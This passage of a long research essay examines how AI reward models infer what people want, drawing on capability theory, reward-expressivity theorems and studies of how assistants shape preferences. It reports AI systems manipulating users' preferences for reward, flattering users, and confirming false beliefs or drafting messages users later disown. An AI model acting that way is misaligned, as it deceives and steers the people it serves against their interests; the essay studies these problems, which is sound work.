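Every inference from a choice depends on what else the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when a system is wrong about those options. In its opening example, a shopper picks an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts, and a robot assumes that she also saw a cheap, dull pack containing more. If she had noticed only the flashy pack, the robot would wrongly conclude that she likes paying more for less. Some errors of this kind do little damage, but in the worst case the robot mistakes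 a good choice for the worst one available and moves towards the opposite of what the person wants.

The student who works night shifts gets home half an hour before the deadline, so guidance is not a real option and she requests a finished essay. The assistant assumes she could have had either. It starts with a 50% probability that she prefers guidance, and assumes that a student requests the kind of help she prefers 80% of the time. After one request, it puts the probability that she prefers finished essays at 80%. After five such requests, the probability is 0.8⁵/(0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵), or 99.9%. An assistant that accounted for her shifts would have stayed at 50%, because her requests are not evidence of what she prefers when she has no alternative.

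Learning about capabilities from choices alone faces a serious difficulty. A choice shows which functioning a person ended up with, but the system must already know her capability set to interpret that choice, so it can't infer the set from the choice alone.

### Rewards for what is possible

Even if a developer had all the information, a reward function might not be able to represent it. In reinforcement learning, an ordinary reward function assigns one number to each action in each state of the world. Researchers call this reward *scalar* because it is a single number, and *Markovian* because it depends on the present state, not on how the system reached it.

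*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines which tasks such a reward can express. It defines a task as a ranking of policies, and a reward expresses the task if ranking the policies by expected total reward gives the same order. This is more demanding than requiring only that one chosen policy come out best, which an ordinary reward can achieve for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate require the whole order because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy, so it matters how a reward ranks the others.

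Their example of a difficult task is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". A robot can obey this without ever returning. They call a reward *modal* if it depends on what is possible in the environment as well as on what happens. An ordinary reward R(s, a) is a function of the state s and the action a. A modal reward R(s, a, τ) also takes τ, which gives the probability of every next state after every action.

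Two buildings each have a lobby and a reading room. In one building, the door between the rooms stays open, while in the other it locks behind anyone who enters the reading room. A robot starts in the lobby and earns 1 point for reaching the reading room, but loses 3 points if it can no longer get back to the lobby.

| | Wait in the lobby | Enter the reading room and stay there |
|---|---|---|
| Door stays open | 0 | 1 |
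| Door locks | 0 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

The robot should enter in the first building and wait in the second. For either building alone, a designer who knows about the door can write an ordinary reward that ranks entering and waiting correctly, giving 1 point for entering in the first building or −2 in the second. But no single ordinary reward works in both. The buildings differ only in the journey back, which a robot that enters and stays never makes. It goes through the same states and takes the same actions in each building, so an ordinary reward gives it the same total.

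Skalse and Abate's theorem generalises this. For any modal reward and any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all the policies in the same order. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the modal reward is *vacuous*, meaning that an ordinary reward can reproduce any difference that its dependence on what is possible makes to the ranking. This second part follows directly from the definition of "vacuous", so the example of the doors is needed to show that a task people might care about is not vacuous.

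A capability is a fact about what a person could do, whether or not they do it. An ordinary reward defined over what students do must give the same score to two students who hand in the same AI-written essay, even if only one of them could have written it. Empowerment avoids this problem because it is a modal objective, meaning that it depends on what a person could do.

A designer could write a separate reward for each environment, but Skalse and Abate reply that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, whereas reinforcement learning is meant to cope with environments the designer doesn't know. For an assistant with millions of users, the designer would need to know which options each user had.

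### Several goals and one number

A developer might try to get around this by scoring ability as a separate goal, alongside the quality of the essay. Skalse and Abate also prove a theorem about combining goals. If each goal has its own reward, and a rule ranks policies by their expected totals on those rewards, then an ordinary reward can express the rule only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of those totals. The theorem extends Harsanyi's result, which is about adding up people's utilities, to reinforcement learning.

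A threshold is not a weighted sum. Let (9, 4) stand for a policy that leads on average to an essay quality of 9 and an unaided writing ability of 4. The developer wants ability to reach 5, and beyond that cares only about the essay. Three preferences follow:

- (6, 5) is better than (9, 4), because an ability of 4 falls short.
- (7, 5) is better than (6, 9), because both reach 5 and the first has the better essay.
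- (7, 5) is better than (6, 5), for the same reason.

Let w₁ be the weight on essay quality and w₂ the weight on ability. The first preference requires 6w₁ + 5w₂ > 9w₁ + 4w₂, which simplifies to w₂ > 3w₁. The second simplifies to w₁ > 4w₂, and the third to w₁ > 0. Together, the first two give w₁ > 4w₂ > 12w₁, which is impossible for a positive w₁. The third preference is necessary because the theorem allows negative weights. Without it, weights of −1 and −1 would fit, and the system would aim to lower both essay quality and ability.

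Skalse and Abate show that, except in special cases, the same problem affects several other natural rules. One ranks policies by their lowest score on any goal. Another ranks them by how many thresholds they reach, which is close to London and Heidari's requirement that a person be able to meet every minimum.

A mixture of the two policies shows why. If finished essays lead to (9, 4) and guidance to (6, 9), an assistant that gives finished essays to half its students and guidance to the other half averages (7.5, 6.5). Under the developer's rule, this mixture ranks above both policies, since it meets the threshold and has better essays than guidance alone. But under an ordinary reward, the mixture's value is the average of the two policies' values, which can't be higher than both.

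The mixture also shows that this rule isn't quite what a defender of capabilities wants, because half the students still end up with an ability of 4, and the others' 9 doesn't help them. A threshold for each student is a different rule, and an ordinary reward can come closer to it if the final state includes the student's ability. For example, the reward could be the essay's quality plus 10 if her ability is at least 5, and just her ability otherwise. The scores are then 16 for (6, 5), 4 for (9, 4), 17 for (7, 5) and 16 for (6, 9). If these are one student's definite results, all three preferences hold. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about rules that apply to averages.

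This reward still lets essay quality compensate for a risk of falling short. A gamble between (9, 5) and (9, 4) has a higher expected reward than a guaranteed (6, 5) as long as the chance of (9, 4) is below 3/15, or 20%. Raising the bonus from 10 to 100 cuts that threshold to about 3%, but no finite bonus makes it zero. This is not solely a flaw in the reward, since no assistant can guarantee that every student will learn to write.

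Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found related gaps without considering capabilities. In an example with the same structure as one of their cases, an assistant may write a student's first essay or her second, but not both, and the developer regards every permitted policy as equally good. If writing either essay alone doesn't reduce the total reward, writing both doesn't either, so any ordinary reward makes the forbidden policy as good as the others. The developer can fix this by including the number of essays already written in the description of the state. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure for checking whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment.

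### What changes when the reward model reads text

These theorems are about rewards over a fixed set of states, whereas the reward model for a language model scores the text of a request and an answer. That text can include information that the simple examples leave out. If the conversation contains the student's last five requests, the score can depend on them. It can also depend on the fact that she wrote her last two essays unaided, or that she faces an oral exam in May, if the conversation mentions it. In the example of the buildings, this is like hanging a sign on the door that shows whether it locks. The two buildings then have different states, so an ordinary reward can assign them different values.

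A neural network also does not have to add up features with fixed weights. It can learn that guidance is better for a student below some level of ability and that a finished essay is fine for one above it. So for language models, the theorems on what a reward can express are a weaker obstacle than they first appear, and they apply in full only to what the text leaves out.

The text of a request usually doesn't show what the user is able to do. Two students with very different abilities could both write "Write me 1,500 words on *Middlemarch* by Monday", and the reward model has to give the same answer the same score for both. Even if a student adds that she could easily write the essay herself, she may be wrong.

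The reward model also has to learn what such information implies, which brings back the problems with the data. Raters would need to see many pairs of requests that differ only in what the student can do, and judge the answers to them differently. Even a reward model that rewards ability can score only descriptions of it. An answer that ends by telling the student she could now write the essay herself might score higher even if she couldn't.

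### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to let the reward depend on a model of what is possible. Skalse and Abate outline a method based on *affordances*, which are side tasks that the system could perform but need not. For each side task, the system learns V, the most reward it could earn on that task from its present state, and the main reward may depend on these values. To keep a robot able to return to its starting point, they suggest multiplying its ordinary reward by tanh(V), where V is the value for the side task of returning. This function is 0 when V is 0 and approaches 1 as V grows, so the robot earns nothing in a place from which it cannot return.

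The same formula can be applied to the student, with "writes an essay unaided" as the side task. If a finished essay has an ordinary reward of 9 and leaves V at 0.3, it scores 9 × tanh(0.3) ≈ 2.6. If guidance has an ordinary reward of 6 and raises V to 0.8, it scores 6 × tanh(0.8) ≈ 4.0. The assistant would therefore prefer guidance, even if the student never writes an essay unaided.

Skalse and Abate did not build or test this method. It also doesn't fully capture a person's capability, because V measures what the system itself could achieve by acting as well as possible. A student who is tired, dyslexic or short of time may achieve much less than the best possible policy would. The assistant would need a model of what she could do given her own conversion factors, as in Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, and ordinary conversations don't provide the evidence to train one.

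Another remedy is to keep the goals separate and train with a constraint. Skalse and Abate cite an existing algorithm that maximises one reward while keeping another above a minimum. A common method is to raise the weight on ability during training whenever ability falls below the minimum, and lower the weight when ability is well above it. The developer then doesn't have to find a single weighting that works everywhere.

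A constraint on *average* ability can leave most students below the target. Suppose the average must reach 5. With the same two policies as before, the mix that meets this constraint with the highest essay quality gives guidance to 20% of students and finished essays to the other 80%. Average ability is then 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5, and average essay quality is 8.4, but the 80% who get finished essays have an ability of only 4. A constraint on the share of students who fall short would be closer to what London and Heidari have in mind, though to apply it the developer would need to measure each student's ability.

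A developer can also train several reward models instead of one, for instance one on students' choices late at night, one on choices they make weeks ahead, and one on how well they later write in an exam hall. Where the three agree, there is little to dispute. Where they disagree, the developer can see the disagreement, which a single model trained on all the data would have averaged away. But someone still has to decide which model the assistant should follow, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that this can't be determined from the students' behaviour alone.

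## Whether preferences shaped by hardship or by AI can be trusted

A developer deciding which of a student's preferences to follow might ask how the student came to have them. She may ask for finished essays because no teacher has ever commented on her drafts and she doesn't expect anyone to start, or because she stopped enjoying writing once an AI assistant began doing it for her. Either way, her preference may be sincere and stable. Philosophers and economists have debated preferences shaped by low expectations since the 1980s, mostly in relation to poverty and women's lives. The concern that an AI system might create the preferences it learns from is newer.

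### Learning to want less

The philosopher Jon Elster based his model of adaptive preferences on Aesop's fox, who wants some grapes, can't reach them and decides that they are sour. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, explains that for Elster a preference is adaptive if it changes to fit what a person can get, without that person's awareness or control. Elster contrasts this with learning, which tends to last. Someone who moves between the city and the country and always prefers the one she is living in has adjusted without learning much about either.

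Nussbaum thinks this definition covers too much. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and later gave up the idea. That fits the fox's pattern, but most people are better off without such ambitions. A peasant who stops wanting political equality is different, she argues, because people have a right to political equality. We therefore need a view of what people are entitled to before we can say which adaptations are bad.

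Sen's cases include people who never had the desire. Nussbaum retells his example of a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 45.6% described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows tended to have worse nutrition and health. If there were equal numbers of each, a system that sent doctors to the people who complained would make about 95% of its visits to the men. The survey is limited as evidence because it recorded how people described their health, not what they wanted. The claim that these widows were in worse health than they reported also rests on how deprived widows generally were, not on medical examinations.

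The women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh are a clearer case. They were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme taught them about health. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They also washed more, kept flies off their food, and would not have chosen to go back to living as they had before. Their discontent rose as their lives improved, so a satisfaction survey might have made the programme look like a failure.

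A reward model could lead to a similar mistake. Suppose that 80% of students at a well-funded university prefer detailed comments on a draft to a standard template, while students at a college where nobody has ever received such comments are evenly split. If the reward model is told which group a student belongs to, it will score comments 1.39 higher than the template for the first group and no higher for the second. If the developer also subtracts 0.5 from the score of longer answers to save money, the university's students get comments and the college's students get templates. A model trained on both groups together, in equal numbers, would score comments 0.62 higher, which is more than the 0.5 subtracted, so everyone would get them. Personalisation usually helps a system serve people who differ, but here it would withhold detailed comments from students who have learned not to expect them.

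### How far satisfaction adapts

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that a common reason for rejecting happiness as the measure of wellbeing is that people adapt to hardship. It therefore matters how much they adapt. If they adapted completely, their happiness ratings would show no trace of hardship. Studies that follow the same people for years suggest that adaptation is usually partial.

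In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas examined two large panel surveys, one German and one British, and found that people's life satisfaction dropped when they became disabled and recovered little in the following years. In 2008 Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated a larger recovery in Britain, of about half the lost satisfaction after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one. Andrew Clark and colleagues (2016) used data on almost 54,000 people in Germany and found that satisfaction fell when people became poor and stayed low for as long as the poverty lasted.

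Low ratings are therefore still useful evidence of hardship. But these studies compare people's ratings with their own earlier ones, and Sen was mostly concerned with people who had never known anything better, so they have no rating from a better time to compare. High ratings are also hard to interpret. If a disabled person says her life is going well, she may have lowered her standards, or outsiders may have overestimated how much her disability matters to her.

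### Whether discounting a preference insults the person who holds it

That last possibility is part of a wider objection to calling preferences adaptive. If theorists call a woman's strongly held preferences unreliable, they seem to be calling her irrational. They also give officials, or AI developers, an excuse to ignore people whom others already ignore.

The philosopher Serene Khader answered this charge in a 2011 book on women's empowerment, arguing that people in bad circumstances usually reason well. A woman who eats less than her husband may be giving up food to keep his goodwill, because she can't afford to leave. Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive only if it is at odds with basic flourishing, arose in conditions that hinder flourishing, and would probably change if those conditions improved. She thinks outsiders who suspect such a preference should discuss it with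 the person and try to improve her options, and that they may learn they were wrong.

An assistant could follow this advice by asking the college student why she wants only a template. If she says she has to leave for work in ten minutes, the template may be the right answer. The developer could also test Khader's prediction by giving detailed comments to a randomly chosen half of the college's students for a term, then asking all the students which kind of help they prefer.

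In *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, Begon (2015) argues that the objection confuses two uses of the term "adaptive preference". It can mean a preference that is an unreliable guide to a person's own best interests, or one that is an unreliable guide to what society owes her. Only the first casts doubt on her judgement. Begon applies the distinction to disability. For example, a wheelchair user who has no interest in the local library may be right about how she wants to spend her time, but the council still owes her a ramp.

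In the same way, the college student may be right that templates suit the life she has, and still have as strong a claim to detailed comments as anyone at the university. Developers therefore have a good reason not to let low expectations reduce what the assistant offers. Her claim is less useful for deciding how the assistant should answer her when she can have either kind of help and chooses the template.

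### When the system changes what people want

In all these cases, the person's circumstances shaped her preferences before she encountered the system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers systems that shape preferences themselves. Russell co-wrote the paper, which partly examines a difficulty for his own view.

To an ordinary reward, which here depends on the state s, the system's action a and the next state s′, they add θ, the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can change both s and θ. The reward is

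R_θ(s, a, s′),

so the same event can earn different rewards depending on which θ evaluates it. A designer who wants to add up rewards over time has to choose a θ for each step.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and values the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0 and each action counts at the value Bob gives it at the time, showing him one conspiracy theory totals −100, two total 0, and three total +100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

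Judging by Bob's original preferences prevents this. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him one, and if he later changes his mind, the system will try to change it back. Judging by his final preferences is worse, because even a system that looks only one step ahead will convert him to get the +100.

No policy is best under both of Bob's sets of preferences, and Carroll and colleagues call such cases *normatively ambiguous*. They also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that seems desirable. For example, a student might hate her first session of writing guidance (−100), discover that she likes writing, and enjoy every later session (+100). Most people would call that education, but the model alone gives no way to tell it from Bob's case.

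### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | How it judges the system's actions | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each moment | Rewards changing her preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By her preferences at the end | Allows any influence she ends up approving of |
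| Initial reward | By her preferences at the start | Can lock those preferences in, or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences she would have had without the system | Rules out helping her improve on them, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her current preferences, using only policies that leave their natural course unchanged | Often permits only doing nothing |
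| Myopic reward | By her current preferences, one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change her preferences |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences she could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

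A system that optimizes initial reward, which scores outcomes by the preferences a person starts with, gains nothing from altering those preferences, but it can still serve the person badly. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The system would make him a poet and keep him one even though he hated it.

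Shortening the system's planning horizon also helps only sometimes. Suppose changing a person's preferences lowers their satisfaction by 100 points at first, then raises it by 1 point a day. A system that plans a month ahead will leave the preferences alone, while one that plans a year ahead will change them. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified case in which preferences can change only once. But a short horizon can favor clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately and only later makes users lose trust in the recommendations. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

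Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD allows influence only if it is "unambiguously desirable". The system's policy must be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could reach, and the system then picks an efficient policy from those that pass. Suppose that, compared with no assistant, a finished essay is worth 4 by the student's present preferences and −2 by those she would have after a term of guidance. Guidance is worth −1 and 5 respectively, and an outline with a few comments is worth 1 by both. Only the outline passes, so if the assistant can't produce one, it should do nothing. The rule can also reject a policy because of preferences that nobody would want the student to have, as long as the system could bring them about.

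Developers already choose among these objectives, usually without saying so. Carroll and colleagues liken recommender systems that maximise clicks over time to real-time reward, and the usual training of language models on human comparisons to final reward, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. They note that this training also resembles myopic reward. These likenesses are approximate. The examples are tiny, and they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would fail with real people.

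### Experiments on lasting change

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on real people. In two of its experiments, people chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with an AI chatbot or a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute conversation. Of those who talked to the AI, 70% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who talked to a person. The shift appeared whichever partner people had originally wanted.

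In a longer test run with OpenAI, the researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, and analysed results for 981 people. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose an AI, a person or both to talk to about personal issues.

| Type of conversation | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a person, before | Would choose a person, after |
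|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

This is good evidence that what people talk about with an AI can change what they want from it. But the groups differed before the trial began, although the analysis adjusts for that, and only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained. Participants also reported what they would choose rather than what they did. They reported this on day 28, so the trial doesn't show whether the change would last through a month without the chatbot.

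In *Tailored to you* (2026), people in every experimental group felt closer to a language model and told it more about themselves as the sessions went on. The researchers don't claim that either change caused the other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed participants through 12 sessions over three weeks to study whether flattering chatbots affect how people feel about talking to each other.

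Experiments on skills are closer to the student's case. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published one in which nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that gave hints, or only their textbooks. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the one that gave hints raised them by 127%. In an exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had used only textbooks, while those who had received hints did about as well as the textbook group.

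Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) ran a smaller trial at Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Both trials tested people soon after practising, so they measure what people failed to learn that day rather than a lasting loss.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics over several months. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The drop might reflect a real loss of skill, but the study wasn't randomised, and the patients or the workload may also have changed.

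### Governing the course of change

If an assistant can't avoid influencing people, developers could try to limit its influence, as Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that preferences have several layers, from momentary wants to goals, identity and values, and that people form them partly by using tools and dealing with others. Their model therefore tracks a person's layered preferences and beliefs over time. It also separates the AI's actions from how designers present them, since a button's position can influence a student as much as the answer behind it.

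The system in their model tries to improve the person's wellbeing, which it can only estimate, subject to five constraints:

- Her layers of preference should not come into growing conflict.
- She should endorse the course of events when she looks back on it.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- Her factual errors, where they affect what she wants, should not get worse.
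- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should favour keeping her options open.

The constraint on facts is the easiest to defend. Kanwal and Tran report that in their own earlier research, students' educational preferences sometimes rested on mistaken folk theories, and changed when the mistakes were corrected. The constraint on looking back has the weakness of final reward, because a system could satisfy it by producing a person who approves. The limit on influence is supposed to prevent that. Writing θₜ for her expected preferences at time t and θ⁰ₜ for what they would be under some baseline, it requires that

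Σ d(θₜ, θ⁰ₜ) ≤ B,

where d is a measure of distance and B is a budget. A second limit applies to the distance at each step.

How we judge an AI's influence on preferences depends a good deal on the baseline. Suppose a student starts out giving learning a weight of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over four weeks, one assistant writes her essays and the other guides her well. With a human tutor, the weight would have been 0.34, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.46 over the same period.

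| Assistant | Weight on learning, weeks 1 to 4 | Total distance from no change | Total distance from the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes her essays | 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Guides her well | 0.36, 0.42, 0.48, 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With a budget of 0.30 and a baseline of no change, the constraint permits the assistant that erodes her interest in learning and forbids the one that builds it. Using the tutor as the baseline reverses both results. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible standard in education, which seems sensible but assumes that tutors' effects on students' preferences are good.

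The proposal acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's existing path reflects discrimination or addiction, and that someone has to decide which changes count as improvements. It is a sketch without experiments, and it leaves the distances, budgets and baselines for others to choose. Resignation could also satisfy its constraints on conflict and regret. For example, a widow who never expected to be well fed may have no regrets, and her wants, goals and values may fit together perfectly.

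### Whether capabilities can decide which changes are good

Nussbaum would say that a widow who can't get enough food is badly off whether or not she minds, because that is bad in itself. Nussbaum argues that procedures for vetting preferences work only if they have moral values built into them, so it is better to start with an account of central goods. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, a capability standard is a privileged reward, which measures every change in a person by what she can do.

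This does settle some cases. A student who learns to enjoy writing and one who learns to be content with finished essays both end up satisfied, but only the first can do more than she could before. The second can do less than before if she is out of practice.

Bob's case is harder, because believing conspiracy theories needn't stop him from doing anything he could do before. To count his conversion as a loss, a developer has to treat weighing evidence as a capability and decide how much of it is enough. The people who came to prefer ChatGPT for personal conversations could presumably still call a friend. Some may find that harder after a year without practice, while others may have had nobody to call, so ChatGPT gave them a new option.

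A standard based on capabilities also doesn't rule out every kind of bad influence. People don't have to use their capabilities, so an assistant could make a person want only its company and still meet the standard, as long as it left her other opportunities intact. Anyone who objects to that needs a rule about how preferences may change, such as Elster's demand that people reflect on their preferences or Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence.

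Nussbaum herself gives people's desires a supporting role. It matters to her that the women in Andhra Pradesh would not go back to their old lives, because she thinks political principles should come from people and what matters to them. Khader's test also relies on what people prefer once their conditions improve. But in experiments by Shi and colleagues, people tended to prefer whichever partner they had just talked to, which suggests some caution. A developer who finds that students prefer guidance after a term of it may have learned only that people like what they are used to.

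A better trial would give guidance to half the students and finished essays to the other half, then let each group try the other kind of help before choosing. If most students in both groups chose guidance, their agreement would be hard to attribute to habit. If each group preferred what it had first, the developer could not tell from those preferences which change was better. The developer could then compare how well the two groups write without the assistant, but would first have to decide that this ability is worth protecting.

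## Whether people's approval of AI answers tracks their interests

A student can approve of an answer when she gets it and regret it months later, even if what she wants has not changed. People often do things they meant to avoid, and they often judge an answer before they know where it will lead. Developers mostly see what people do and their immediate ratings of answers.

### Two selves and one record of behaviour

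Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. Her host concludes that she loves them and refills the bowl, but she was hoping somebody would take it away. The researchers built a model to show that an online platform can make the same mistake even if its only goal is to benefit its users.

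In the model, a user looks at one item after another. Her reflective self gets an average value of v from each item while she is interested, and gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, the probability that she is still interested is q. Her impulsive self takes the next item with probability p, before the reflective self can decide to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". The reflective self decides whether to visit at all, and foresees how the visit will go. If she visits, her expected net benefit, S, and the expected number of items she looks at, T, are

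S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the time when she wants to be there and the second covers the time after she has had enough. The platform observes T but not S. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed (T) | Net benefit (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
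| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The platform can double a user's viewing from 5 items to 10 by doubling her benefit or by eliminating it, and the length of her visits doesn't show which it has done. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can vary only moreishness, the level that maximises viewing always leaves her with no net benefit. Above that level she quits altogether, even though her viewing had risen steadily until then. If more moreish content is also more valuable, a little moreishness can be good for her, but maximising viewing still eliminates her net benefit.

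An assistant that ends every answer by offering to do the next part of the task is moreish in this sense. A student who opened it to check one reference could leave with three finished pages she had not meant to ask for.

In the model, the reflective self predicts her visits correctly, so she never expects to be worse off than she would be without the platform. She loses only the benefit a better platform would have given her. Someone who underestimates how long she will stay could end up worse off than without the platform. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, which Sugden would dispute.

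Users can try to correct the system themselves. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) studies how far ahead they would have to plan, using the example of a therapy chatbot that can keep people talking by affirming whatever they feel. Suppose affirmation keeps a user talking for 30 minutes, and a more challenging conversation that does her more good keeps her for 12. A system that maximises conversation time will go on affirming her unless she rejects affirmation more than 60% of the time, because accepting it 40% of the time brings its average down to 12 minutes. Each time she rejects it she gives up some comfort now, which is worthwhile only if she cares enough about later conversations. Shirali proves that users can steer the system if they look far enough ahead, but otherwise end up being steered by it.

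He also finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click with no other effect, can greatly reduce how far ahead a user needs to plan, because she can object without leaving. This result is theoretical and assumes the algorithm already understands its users' strategies, but it gives developers a reason to let people say "I didn't really want this" while they keep using the product.

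### Evidence from conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of a similar conflict in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions go against her values. A transcript seldom shows what somebody's values are, so they mainly measured the potential for each of these:

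- **Reality distortion potential:** the assistant could lead the user to false beliefs, for instance by confirming that her colleagues are conspiring against her.
- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values, for instance by sending her partner messages that the assistant wrote.

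To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from none to severe. Reality distortion potential was the most common kind graded severe, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Even at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were graded severe in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

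Moderate cases were much more common, and their frequency depended on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Users usually asked for what they got, whether confirmation of a suspicion, a verdict on a partner or a script to send, and they seldom pushed back.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, and found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some people who sent messages the assistant had drafted later told it that what they had sent "wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot.

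Sharma and colleagues measured users' approval of such conversations in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Approval was also above average where users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users had acted against their values or accepted judgements that weren't their own, and they often expressed regret in those conversations. So people mark an answer down when they discover that it harmed them, but may approve of it more than usual if they never find out.

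These ratings don't prove that users prefer disempowering answers, because each applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. People who confide in a chatbot might be grateful for almost any sympathetic answer, although the pattern held across subjects. Experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, compared responses by having people discuss a personal conflict with either a flattering or a less flattering AI model. Those who got the flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends, but they rated its answers as better and were more eager to use it again.

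### What a preference model rewards

Thumbs-up ratings would matter less if training corrected for them, so Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which a user invites a disempowering reply and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each.

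The researchers used best-of-N sampling, in which the preference model scores N answers and the highest-scoring one is kept. The share of disempowering answers hardly changed as N increased, so the preference model neither favoured nor penalised them much. It was therefore better than raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it gave users no reliable protection. The prompts were artificial, and the AI grader was inconsistent. It sometimes passed one answer and failed another that gave the same advice, because only the first had added something like "but you know best".

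The study has other weaknesses. Over 95% of the AI's severity grades were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they could not follow anyone over time. They also could not show that Claude caused the beliefs it confirmed. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, though a company has little reason to exaggerate how often its own product might mislead people. Outsiders can't check the conversations, although the authors published their grading instructions.

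The study also does not measure capability directly. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by outcomes, unlike empowerment measures, which count what a person could do. For example, they do not regard someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS as disempowered. Under their definition, losing a skill matters only if a person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by her own values. An assistant that wrote all of a student's essays might therefore not count as disempowering her. They also hold that people must discover their own values, so an assistant that decided for her that she ought to learn to write would itself risk disempowering her. Their findings are a reason to distrust approval, but not an argument for merit goods.

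### Where sycophancy comes from

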